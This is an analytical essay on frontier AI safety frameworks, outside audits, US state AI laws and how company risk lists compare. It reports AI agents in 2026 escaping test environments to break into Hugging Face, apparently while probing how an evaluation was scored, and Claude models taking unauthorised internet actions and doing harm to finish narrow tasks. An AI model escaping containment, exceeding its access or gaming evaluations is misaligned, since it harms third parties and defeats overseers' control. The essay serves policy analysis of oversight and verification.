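These dangers apply much more to some material than to the rest. A developer can publish its thresholds, the reasons for them, its overall conclusions and the incidents it has already fixed without giving an attacker much help. Detailed attack paths, test questions and techniques for removing safeguards are better kept among vetted developers and evaluators. Most of what the public needs to judge a release decision is in the first group, so the risk of helping attackers doesn't justify withholding a whole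 assessment.

However, restricting the rest to a vetted group makes it what economists call a club good, and careful companies are the most likely to be members. The developers outside the group are often the ones whose mistakes attackers would exploit. An intermediary could at least warn them that a particular safeguard fails and tell them what to use instead, without explaining how to break the original.

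## The case for outside verification and legal duties

An intermediary can warn other developers about a failed safeguard only if the company lets it see the failure. At present, each company decides what outsiders see. It also writes its own safety framework, runs the tests, judges whether its model passed, and earns money if the model passes. Supporters of outside verification think better thresholds and a published risk tolerance won't help much while the same company does all of this.

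*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company's own assessments tend to fall short even when its staff are honest. Close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, and managers with a release date to meet may press the safety team to test less or approve early. Outside testers at the British and American government AI institutes have already found safety issues before release, which developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues don't think publishing more would be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and most readers couldn't interpret them. Investors have the same difficulty with a company's accounts, so they rely on auditors who can examine the confidential records.

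### Scoring what companies promise

Outsiders can at least check what a company has promised, since the frameworks are public. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working at SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from the plan by Campos and colleagues, who want developers to set a risk tolerance first. One criterion is whether the company states in its framework the most risk it will accept in each domain, even if only by describing a scenario.

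A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately well, and 100% if nobody could reasonably ask for more. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores. The group published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

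Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI was second at 33%, and Cohere was last at 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions.

| Dimension | What the criteria ask | Median | Best company | Best passages combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company finds risks, including ones nobody has listed | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and how its thresholds follow from that | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
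| Risk treatment | Which safeguards it will use, and how it checks that they work | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, and what the public learns | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

For the last column, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any company earned on each criterion. A company that copied the passages behind those scores into its own framework would score 54%, three times the median. Developers can't easily call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. The 54% is probably a little too high, though, because scoring involves judgement and taking the highest of twelve scores tends to favour those where the graders were generous.

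The gap between the median and the combined score is widest in governance, where companies have the weakest excuse. Estimating the probability of an epidemic may need methods that don't exist yet, but companies can already appoint a risk officer. Even so, the median company scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors. In analysis and evaluation, the industry's best passages combined score only 39%, which fits the developers' claim that this part is still immature.

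The criteria behind these low totals describe what nuclear power and aviation do after decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues call them an aspirational benchmark. A company loses marks for preferring capability thresholds to a risk tolerance. A score of 18% therefore measures how closely a company matches SaferAI's ideal, which may not be the same as how safe it is. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. They finished the current version of the paper after February 2026, but it scores version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and Meta's earlier framework, both of which the companies have since replaced.

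The largest limitation of the scores is that they measure what companies write rather than what they do. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A company can earn marks by promising to hire outside auditors, then choose ones with little expertise. Another company that takes great care in practice but writes a short framework might score badly. Stelling and colleagues say that outsiders can't tell such companies apart without independent audits.

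The Future of Life Institute tries to assess companies' conduct more directly. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including what tests a company ran, how it treats whistleblowers, and what harm its products have already done. The Institute collects public evidence and sends each company a survey. Seven outside experts then grade each domain from A to F, and the Institute averages their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. No company got higher than a D+ in existential safety, the domain that covers plans for keeping control of much more capable systems.

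Both rankings put Anthropic just ahead of OpenAI, but they differ on Meta. Stelling and colleagues place Meta a point above Google DeepMind because its framework makes more explicit commitments, while the Institute's reviewers, who look at more than the framework, place it well below.

Each reviewer decides how to weigh the evidence, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Only five companies answered the survey, and they are the five with the highest grades. Answering could have helped their grades, because it is one of the indicators and it tells reviewers about good practices they might not otherwise learn about. Open companies may also be more careful.

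OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in this index, whose evidence cutoff was about five weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers may have graded correctly, since OpenAI had run a broad set of tests. But no reader of OpenAI's publications could have known that the company wasn't running its monitoring on the model that escaped.

### What the law requires at each step

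A bad grade matters only to a company that cares about its reputation. A law can require every large developer to have a framework, set out what the framework must contain, penalise a company that ignores it, and give someone the right to check compliance.

Europe follows the risk-management approach most closely. A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice has to identify its model's "systemic risks", the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. It then has to model how each risk could lead to harm, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead. The company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Code specifies what its framework has to cover, and the company must give that framework to the EU's AI Office. European officials can therefore object that a framework is inadequate, whereas Californian officials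 are mostly limited to objecting when a company hasn't followed its own framework.

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois modeled SB 315 on it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed that bill in July 2026. The table compares large developers' main duties under the two laws, using two law-firm summaries from the National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

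| | California's SB 53 | Illinois' SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | January 2028 |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Publish it, maintain it and review it every year |
| New model | Publish a report with the results of safety assessments before deployment | Publish a report with a summary of the risk assessment by the time of deployment |
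| Serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may die or be badly hurt | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone may die or be badly hurt |
| Outside audit | None | Every year |
| Who enforces it | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general |

California's law also covers the period before release. Every three months, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Each violation of the law carries a penalty of at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to have these duties. Members of the public can't sue over a violation, but employees can sue if they suffer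 retaliation for reporting a danger.

California's definition of a reportable incident has a gap. According to the National Law Review, a loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, and deception counts if a model uses it against its own developer to get around safety controls. Nobody reported injuries from the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report it may have depended on whether the models had deceived OpenAI, even though they had hacked another company. The deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring will have less to report. Mondaq lists "discover" among the terms that the law leaves undefined.

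New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same computing threshold and also requires frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three states' laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes almost every major developer in the world.

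Illinois is the first state to require audits. Its auditors will check whether a company followed its own framework, which is useful, but not whether the framework was any good. A company that sets its biology threshold too high could pass every year by following it. The audits also start late for a fast-moving industry, since a model released in autumn 2026 will be more than a year old before the first compulsory audit.

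### The first year of SB 53

California's lawmakers had to act before anyone knew which safety practices work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, calls this an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may lock in useless rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and the state gains powers to check their claims. The evidence can then inform stricter laws. Ziosi and her co-authors consider SB 53 a critical first step, but say California still needs to build more capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

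In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the American advocacy group ARI argues that California has no systematic way to find out whether companies comply with the law. It predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The September 2026 dispute over OpenAI's compliance began similarly. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, reports that a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign each risk a level from one to three. The Midas Project found no such levels for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, or GPT-6 Astra.

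OpenAI denies breaking the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. This defense is reasonable for cyberattacks, which that framework covers, but weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says it doesn't assess separately. But the absence of published levels doesn't prove that OpenAI never assigned any. An auditor could probably settle that question quickly by asking to see the assessments. Outsiders can only compare documents, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a developer violating its own framework.

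California then sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. Those older laws may be attractive partly because they offer stronger remedies. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

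The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also claims that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out the company over a problem every major laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

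These are one side's allegations, and the two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that Bonta opened a formal investigation and issued a subpoena in September. His office says OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded mostly with public material and redacted messages. If that is right, a state with subpoena powers was still trying to establish basic facts four months after the attack. This is perhaps the best practical argument for giving an outsider regular access before anything goes wrong.

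### How an audit would work

In a third-party audit, an independent body checks whether a developer's claims are true and whether the developer follows its own procedures. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also judge the company against the law and industry best practice. This would catch a framework that is faithfully followed but inadequate, which an Illinois audit could miss. Several of these researchers work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit if audits became compulsory, but their proposal is the most detailed description of how audits would work.

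They insist that auditors examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might find that a company's public chatbot has good safeguards, while staff use an experimental model with fewer restrictions or the company keeps its model weights on a poorly protected server. The company might also loosen a filter on the chatbot the week after the auditor leaves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models during testing, so an audit of OpenAI's public products alone would have missed them.

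How much an auditor can find depends on time and access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance.

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they could detect | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Some mistakes, mainly about one system | Yes, after early pilots |
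| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, past incidents, and staff in several departments | More mistakes, including in how the company makes decisions | Expected by mid-2026 with investment |
| 3. High | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and anything else that worries the auditor | Subtle mistakes and some deliberate deception | Not yet |
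| 4. Very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Serious deception | Not yet |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the second level, auditors would repeat some of the company's tests to see whether they get the same results. They would also check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. They could not reliably catch a company that set out to deceive them.

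Companies worry about losing trade secrets, but they already show confidential information to accountants and possible buyers. A few auditors could read the most sensitive documents at a company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and an AI system could summarise material that outsiders may not read.

Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. Concordia AI and DeepSeek partly addressed this by agreeing the fee in advance, but an auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop around. They also want a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, and research into other ways to pay auditors. Finally, they propose a body that would oversee auditors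 and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the company could correct factual errors in an audit report but not change its conclusions. Auditors would send the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Illinois has chosen a similar arrangement, with full reports going to its emergency management agency and its attorney general. Brundage and colleagues also want each report to list the conditions under which it stops being valid, since a new tool or a changed filter can make a finding wrong within days. For the same reason, they would supplement periodic audits with automated monitoring and an extra review after any major release or serious incident.

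### Anthropic's draft of a federal law

No federal law yet requires any of this. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relayed a Politico report that Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test frontier models, disclose the results, and let independent evaluators periodically assess both the models and their developers. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a company could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

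An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. This may be the best part of the draft, because an evaluator with a legal duty to report can't keep quiet to please a client. But the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. This is a high bar, since California uses that scale to decide which risks a company must plan for, not how close a disaster must be before the government can act.

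The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other department or agency could suspend a model's development or use. Anthropic has a direct interest in this rule because in June 2026 the government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department did this with an export-control order. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it could also delay a justified suspension.

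The draft would also override certain state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, so whether the draft is consistent with that position depends on how strong it is. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other laboratories had, but he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill introduced over the summer. A developer that drafts the law has even more influence than one that drafts its own framework, because it is also proposing terms for its competitors.

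Agreement on a single standard may take a while. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that states and countries still disagree about definitions and scope, and noted that such details have often held up legislation.

### Too few auditors, too much paper

The most immediate objection to outside verification is that hardly anyone can do it. An auditor needs to understand AI evaluation, security and corporate governance, and someone who does can usually get a job at a developer. The field is small. One of the writers of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the Californian office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues accept that the number of auditors has to grow quickly, and that growing too quickly would lower their quality. They suggest that organisations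 work together when none has all the necessary skills. A waiting period between jobs would protect auditors' independence but worsen the shortage.

Another danger is that developers will comply only on paper. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could turn into box-ticking, and a law that holds companies to their own frameworks may encourage this. OpenAI faced an accusation over its risk levels because it had promised something specific. If it had promised to assess risks "as appropriate", the Midas Project would have struggled to show a breach, and an auditor would have had little to check. A lawyer might therefore advise a developer to make its next framework vaguer. Legislators can counter this by specifying what a framework must contain, so that a vague one also breaks the law. The EU's Code partly does this, and Illinois lists topics a framework must address, such as thresholds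 for catastrophic risk and the protection of model weights.

Audits also cost money, especially thorough ones. The states have mostly spared small companies by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. More developers will come under the lighter duties, though. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models now exceed the 10²⁶ threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue limit also means that a start-up with little revenue could release a dangerous model without an audit. Public money could pay for such companies' audits, as it could for their tests.

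A further difficulty is that Brundage and colleagues designed their audits for companies that keep their weights private. They say that only part of the proposal applies to other developers, which include those that release their weights.

The most serious objection is that legislators may write immature methods into law. California nearly did this with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 passed a year later without the requirement. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's section on third-party audits, although its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive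 Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that audits could return under the next governor.

All three states have already written one doubtful method into law, the threshold for computing power, although the Frontier Model Forum prefers capability tests. California's final bill also removed the attorney general's power to make rules under the law. The state's Department of Technology can recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them, which may take longer than developing a new model.

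This objection is strong against laws that prescribe a particular test or a numerical limit for biology. It is weaker against audits, because much of what an auditor checks doesn't depend on unsettled science. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it described, or who overruled the safety team, without knowing the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic. An auditor could also have checked whether OpenAI's monitoring was switched on during the July tests.

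## Which risks the frameworks cover and which they miss

An auditor who checks a company against its own safety framework will assess only the risks the company chose to put in it. The leading American developers all include biological and chemical weapons, but they agree much less on which other risks to cover. In July 2026, some of their models caused a type of problem that most of the frameworks barely described.

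### Five risks, company by company

In the table, "exploratory" means the company has drafted thresholds but expects to change them, and "monitored" means it studies or watches for the risk but has no thresholds for it. OpenAI has two rows because its voluntary framework and its legal one differ.

| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Large-scale manipulation |
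|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, v3.4 (July 2026) | Two thresholds | Absent | Threshold | Threshold | Absent |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 (April 2025) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Monitored | Absent |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, as part of loss of control | Exploratory | Monitored |
| Google DeepMind, v3.0 with additions of April 2026 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Exploratory | Threshold |
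| Meta, v1.1 (July 2025) | Threshold | Threshold | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| xAI (August 2025) | Named | Named | Not listed | Named | Not listed |

The rows for Meta and xAI follow the Future of Life Institute's reading of their 2025 frameworks, which both companies have since replaced. "Named" means xAI lists the risk among its scenarios. Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains on 17 April 2026, according to an updated post (Google DeepMind, 2025). These supplement its Critical Capability Levels, which it reserves for the threats that need its strictest measures.

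The companies' frameworks cover different risks partly because they disagree about how severe a harm must be to count. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for the most severe outcomes, such as threats to human existence or to the basic stability of global systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses California's much lower thresholds, so it covers far smaller disasters than the other two.

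European rules partly explain which risks the frameworks cover. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers all four, so manipulation returned to an OpenAI framework about a year after the company dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework.

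Although OpenAI names manipulation as a risk again, it has written no levels for it. The company argues that monitoring how people use a model after release works better against influence operations than testing the model beforehand. This argument has some merit, because a propaganda campaign's success depends on fake accounts and a receptive audience as well as on the text. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to provide much of the defence but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking the ability. Monitoring after release would also come too late if a model could manipulate the company's own staff before release. Google DeepMind has written a threshold for manipulation, so doing so is at least possible. Anthropic consulted experts about persuasive models for an earlier version of its policy and decided that the ability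 wasn't yet well enough understood to include.

Anthropic has the firmest commitment on loss of control in the table, but it is narrow. The threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that would irreversibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

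OpenAI's exploratory tiers depend much more on what the model can do. A model reaches the middle tier when it does complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several methods of detection. It reaches the top tier when it outperforms the best experts at most complex projects and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. A company could cross Anthropic's threshold just by giving an existing model more access, which would not change the model's tier under OpenAI's wording. Anthropic's version seems better suited to this risk, which depends heavily on where people use the model.

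Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. For example, if researchers' computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, a ninefold gain overall, the doubled rate would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, per year.

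In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second case doesn't cover AI that only keeps progress at its old pace when it would otherwise have slowed. AI could therefore do much of the research without crossing the threshold, unless it could also replace the researchers. Anthropic admits it has found this threshold difficult to define.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state programmes with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the weapons thresholds in version 3.4 refer only to chemical and biological weapons. The higher of these applies if a model could stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

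### Anthropic's missing cyber category

Anthropic's framework listed cyber operations as a risk under investigation until February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the category. Version 2.2, which Anterola and colleagues quote, described models that could automate sophisticated and destructive attacks. Anthropic acknowledged that these "could pose serious risks" but put off setting a threshold and safeguards.

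Anthropic has not restored the cyber category. It has issued four updates since, and none of their changelog entries mentions cyber. The entries describe new wording for the AI research and biology thresholds, wider powers for the trust that helps oversee the company, and rules about the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The entry for version 3.0 calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate explanation.

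Anthropic's policy may have no cyber threshold because it is meant to focus on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most, and it defines catastrophe very narrowly. Most cyberattacks, even very expensive ones, don't threaten human existence or the stability of global systems. But an attack on several countries' power grids might, so the definition alone doesn't explain why the policy has no cyber threshold.

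The timing was awkward because, by April, partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were using its Mythos models to search their own systems for security flaws. They had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Defenders can now fix those flaws, but a model that finds so many would be just as useful to an attacker.

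Anthropic does restrict this ability, through a separate programme. Since October, verified security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The first is for defensive work such as analysing malware, the second adds attacks on systems the applicant has permission to test, and the third is for a few organisations that test power grids, telephone networks and similar targets. Anthropic and the US government review applicants for the third level together.

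The company tested these controls on its Claude Opus 5.5 model with ten multistage hacking challenges, making five attempts at each.

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defensive work | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Authorised attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The safeguards evidently made a large difference in this test. When nothing blocked the model, it completed 68% of its attempts (last row).

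On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the company is willing to wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

A gap in the table doesn't necessarily mean that a company neglects the risk. Anthropic has probably done more about hacking than some companies that have a cyber threshold, but it hasn't committed to continuing. If it released the delayed model in January with weak protections, it wouldn't breach a cyber threshold, because it doesn't have one. Its Risk Reports don't have to cover cyber risks either, because the policy requires them to include only the threat models behind its listed thresholds.

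### Looking for risks that nobody has listed

With a fixed list, every model gets the same checks, a company can track results from one model to the next, and outsiders can see when a risk disappears from the list, as they did with Anthropic's cyber category. However, a company that only works through its list will miss any risk it didn't think of when writing the list.

Under the EU's Code, signatories therefore assess the four named risks and follow a structured process to find others. Their testing should include open-ended sessions that look for unexpected behaviour. In these sessions, an evaluator might give the model a long task in a realistic setting and study everything it does, rather than count its right answers to set questions as in an ordinary test. In this way, limited internal use of OpenAI's long-running model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed.

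A Future of Life Institute indicator compares companies with this part of the Code. It records separately how each company chose its known risks and how it looks for unknown ones. The table summarises its findings on the 2025 frameworks.

| Company | How it chose its listed risks | How it looks for others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commissioned research, experts, forecasters and talks with other companies | No specified steps before release, though red-teaming and bug bounties may help |
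| OpenAI | A structured assessment using its own research and outside feedback | Adversarial testing, red-teaming and bug bounties |
| Google DeepMind | "Early research", with no formal method described | A promise to keep assessing other domains, and early-warning tests |
| Meta | Starts from catastrophic outcomes and traces what could cause them | Workshops with experts, then new tests for anything they identify |
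| xAI | No formal process described | No specified process, though it stresses realistic test settings |

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are missing from the table because they had no framework to assess. Meta's procedure is the clearest of the five, and the only one that links discovering a new risk to designing a new test.

Red-teaming and bug bounties are weaker evidence of an open search for new risks than they may appear. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to report flaws, and it usually decides which flaws it will pay for. Someone paid to get a model to discuss viruses will find new routes to a risk already on the list, but has little reason to report that AI agents cooperate in ways nobody intended.

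Companies can also review incidents to see what people have actually done with their models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. According to Anthropic, attackers can now work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, at every stage of an attack. It considers this a greater danger than AI that develops new ways to exploit software, which many commentators worry about most. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber partly reflects the concern about speed and scale, while half of its Critical threshold is about new exploits.

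Incident reviews can also correct assumptions about which attackers are dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorted a year of attacks that involved AI using a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. The patterns cast doubt on the usual assumption that attackers who are more technically sophisticated, or who use more techniques, pose a greater threat. Several companies define their biological thresholds by the skill of the person a model would help. If the same finding held for biology, which nobody has shown, those definitions might need to change.

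In biology, Anthropic's review showed how hard it can be to recognise misuse. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered how the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so their safeguards were mostly aimed at novices. It can't give the same assurance about its current models and has restricted a wide range of biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

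The same review found spyware vendors and state-sponsored propaganda. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for surveillance or manipulation, which the company handles through its usage policy instead. Anthropic reviews incidents well, but its findings don't necessarily change the framework.

Incident reviews miss misuse that a company fails to detect and kinds of catastrophe that haven't happened yet. Experts can imagine such catastrophes, which is a good reason to hold workshops like Meta's, though they will also imagine some that never happen. A company needs both incident reviews and workshops, and a rule for deciding when to add a new finding to its list of risks.

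### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of some unreleased agents when they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR reviewed the incident independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. To METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored.

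Other developers had related cases. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and other organisations' systems during security evaluations. It attributed them to a misconfigured test environment at an outside company, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet in another test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a configuration mistake can't be the whole explanation.

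Anthropic had come to a similar conclusion by the end of August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It blamed a failure of operational security and two problems in the models: they reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they would do harm to complete a narrow task. ITPro also reports that one outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Several developers can therefore share a weakness that none of them would find by listing what its own models can do.

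OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework came closest to describing the risk in advance. Two months before the break-in, it defined loss of control to include a model that evades its developer's controls. The definition also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Hacking is not among those crimes, but the break-in fits the first part of the definition because the agents got around OpenAI's controls.

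The Preparedness Framework usefully links a model's cyber ability to safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cyber is the only category in which a model's ability triggers these safeguards. This makes some sense, because a model that can't hack will find it hard to escape containment. It also makes the safeguards depend heavily on the cyber threshold, and the critique separately expresses moderate concern about where OpenAI set it.

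Anthropic's policy fitted the events less well. Its loss-of-control threshold is about sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely, and a model breaking into a company's systems to complete an exercise is much more ordinary. A cyber category might not have helped either, because the old one was about attacks that a model could enhance or automate, and it never had specified safeguards.

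Even so, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August the company raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents. The rating concerns models that tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic's accompanying *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument that misalignment poses little danger on eight claims, one of which is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. The incidents don't refute this claim, since none of them led to a catastrophe, but they do make it the one that outside reviewers should examine most closely, because if the company has overlooked a route to disaster, its other evidence may not address that route.

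The frameworks covered the period before release even less well. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and the company didn't give any model that rating until September. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to those it uses internally, when the risk comes from a model evading oversight. The July agents might have been such a case, but the wording lets OpenAI decide.

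Anthropic must add an unreleased internal model to its Risk Reports if the model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that a model meets this test. This deadline is reasonable for a model that employees will use for months, but it gives no protection during an evaluation that lasts a few days.

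The frameworks also hardly considered the danger of testing itself. To learn the full extent of what a model can do, evaluators often have to lower its safeguards and give it tools and a target to attack. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes growing evidence that leading models can plan and carry out attacks, particularly when safeguards are lowered. A developer that follows its framework carefully will run more of these tests, and the tests get more dangerous as the models improve. Developers should run them more safely rather than stop, because without testing they would know even less about their models.

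### What the companies changed

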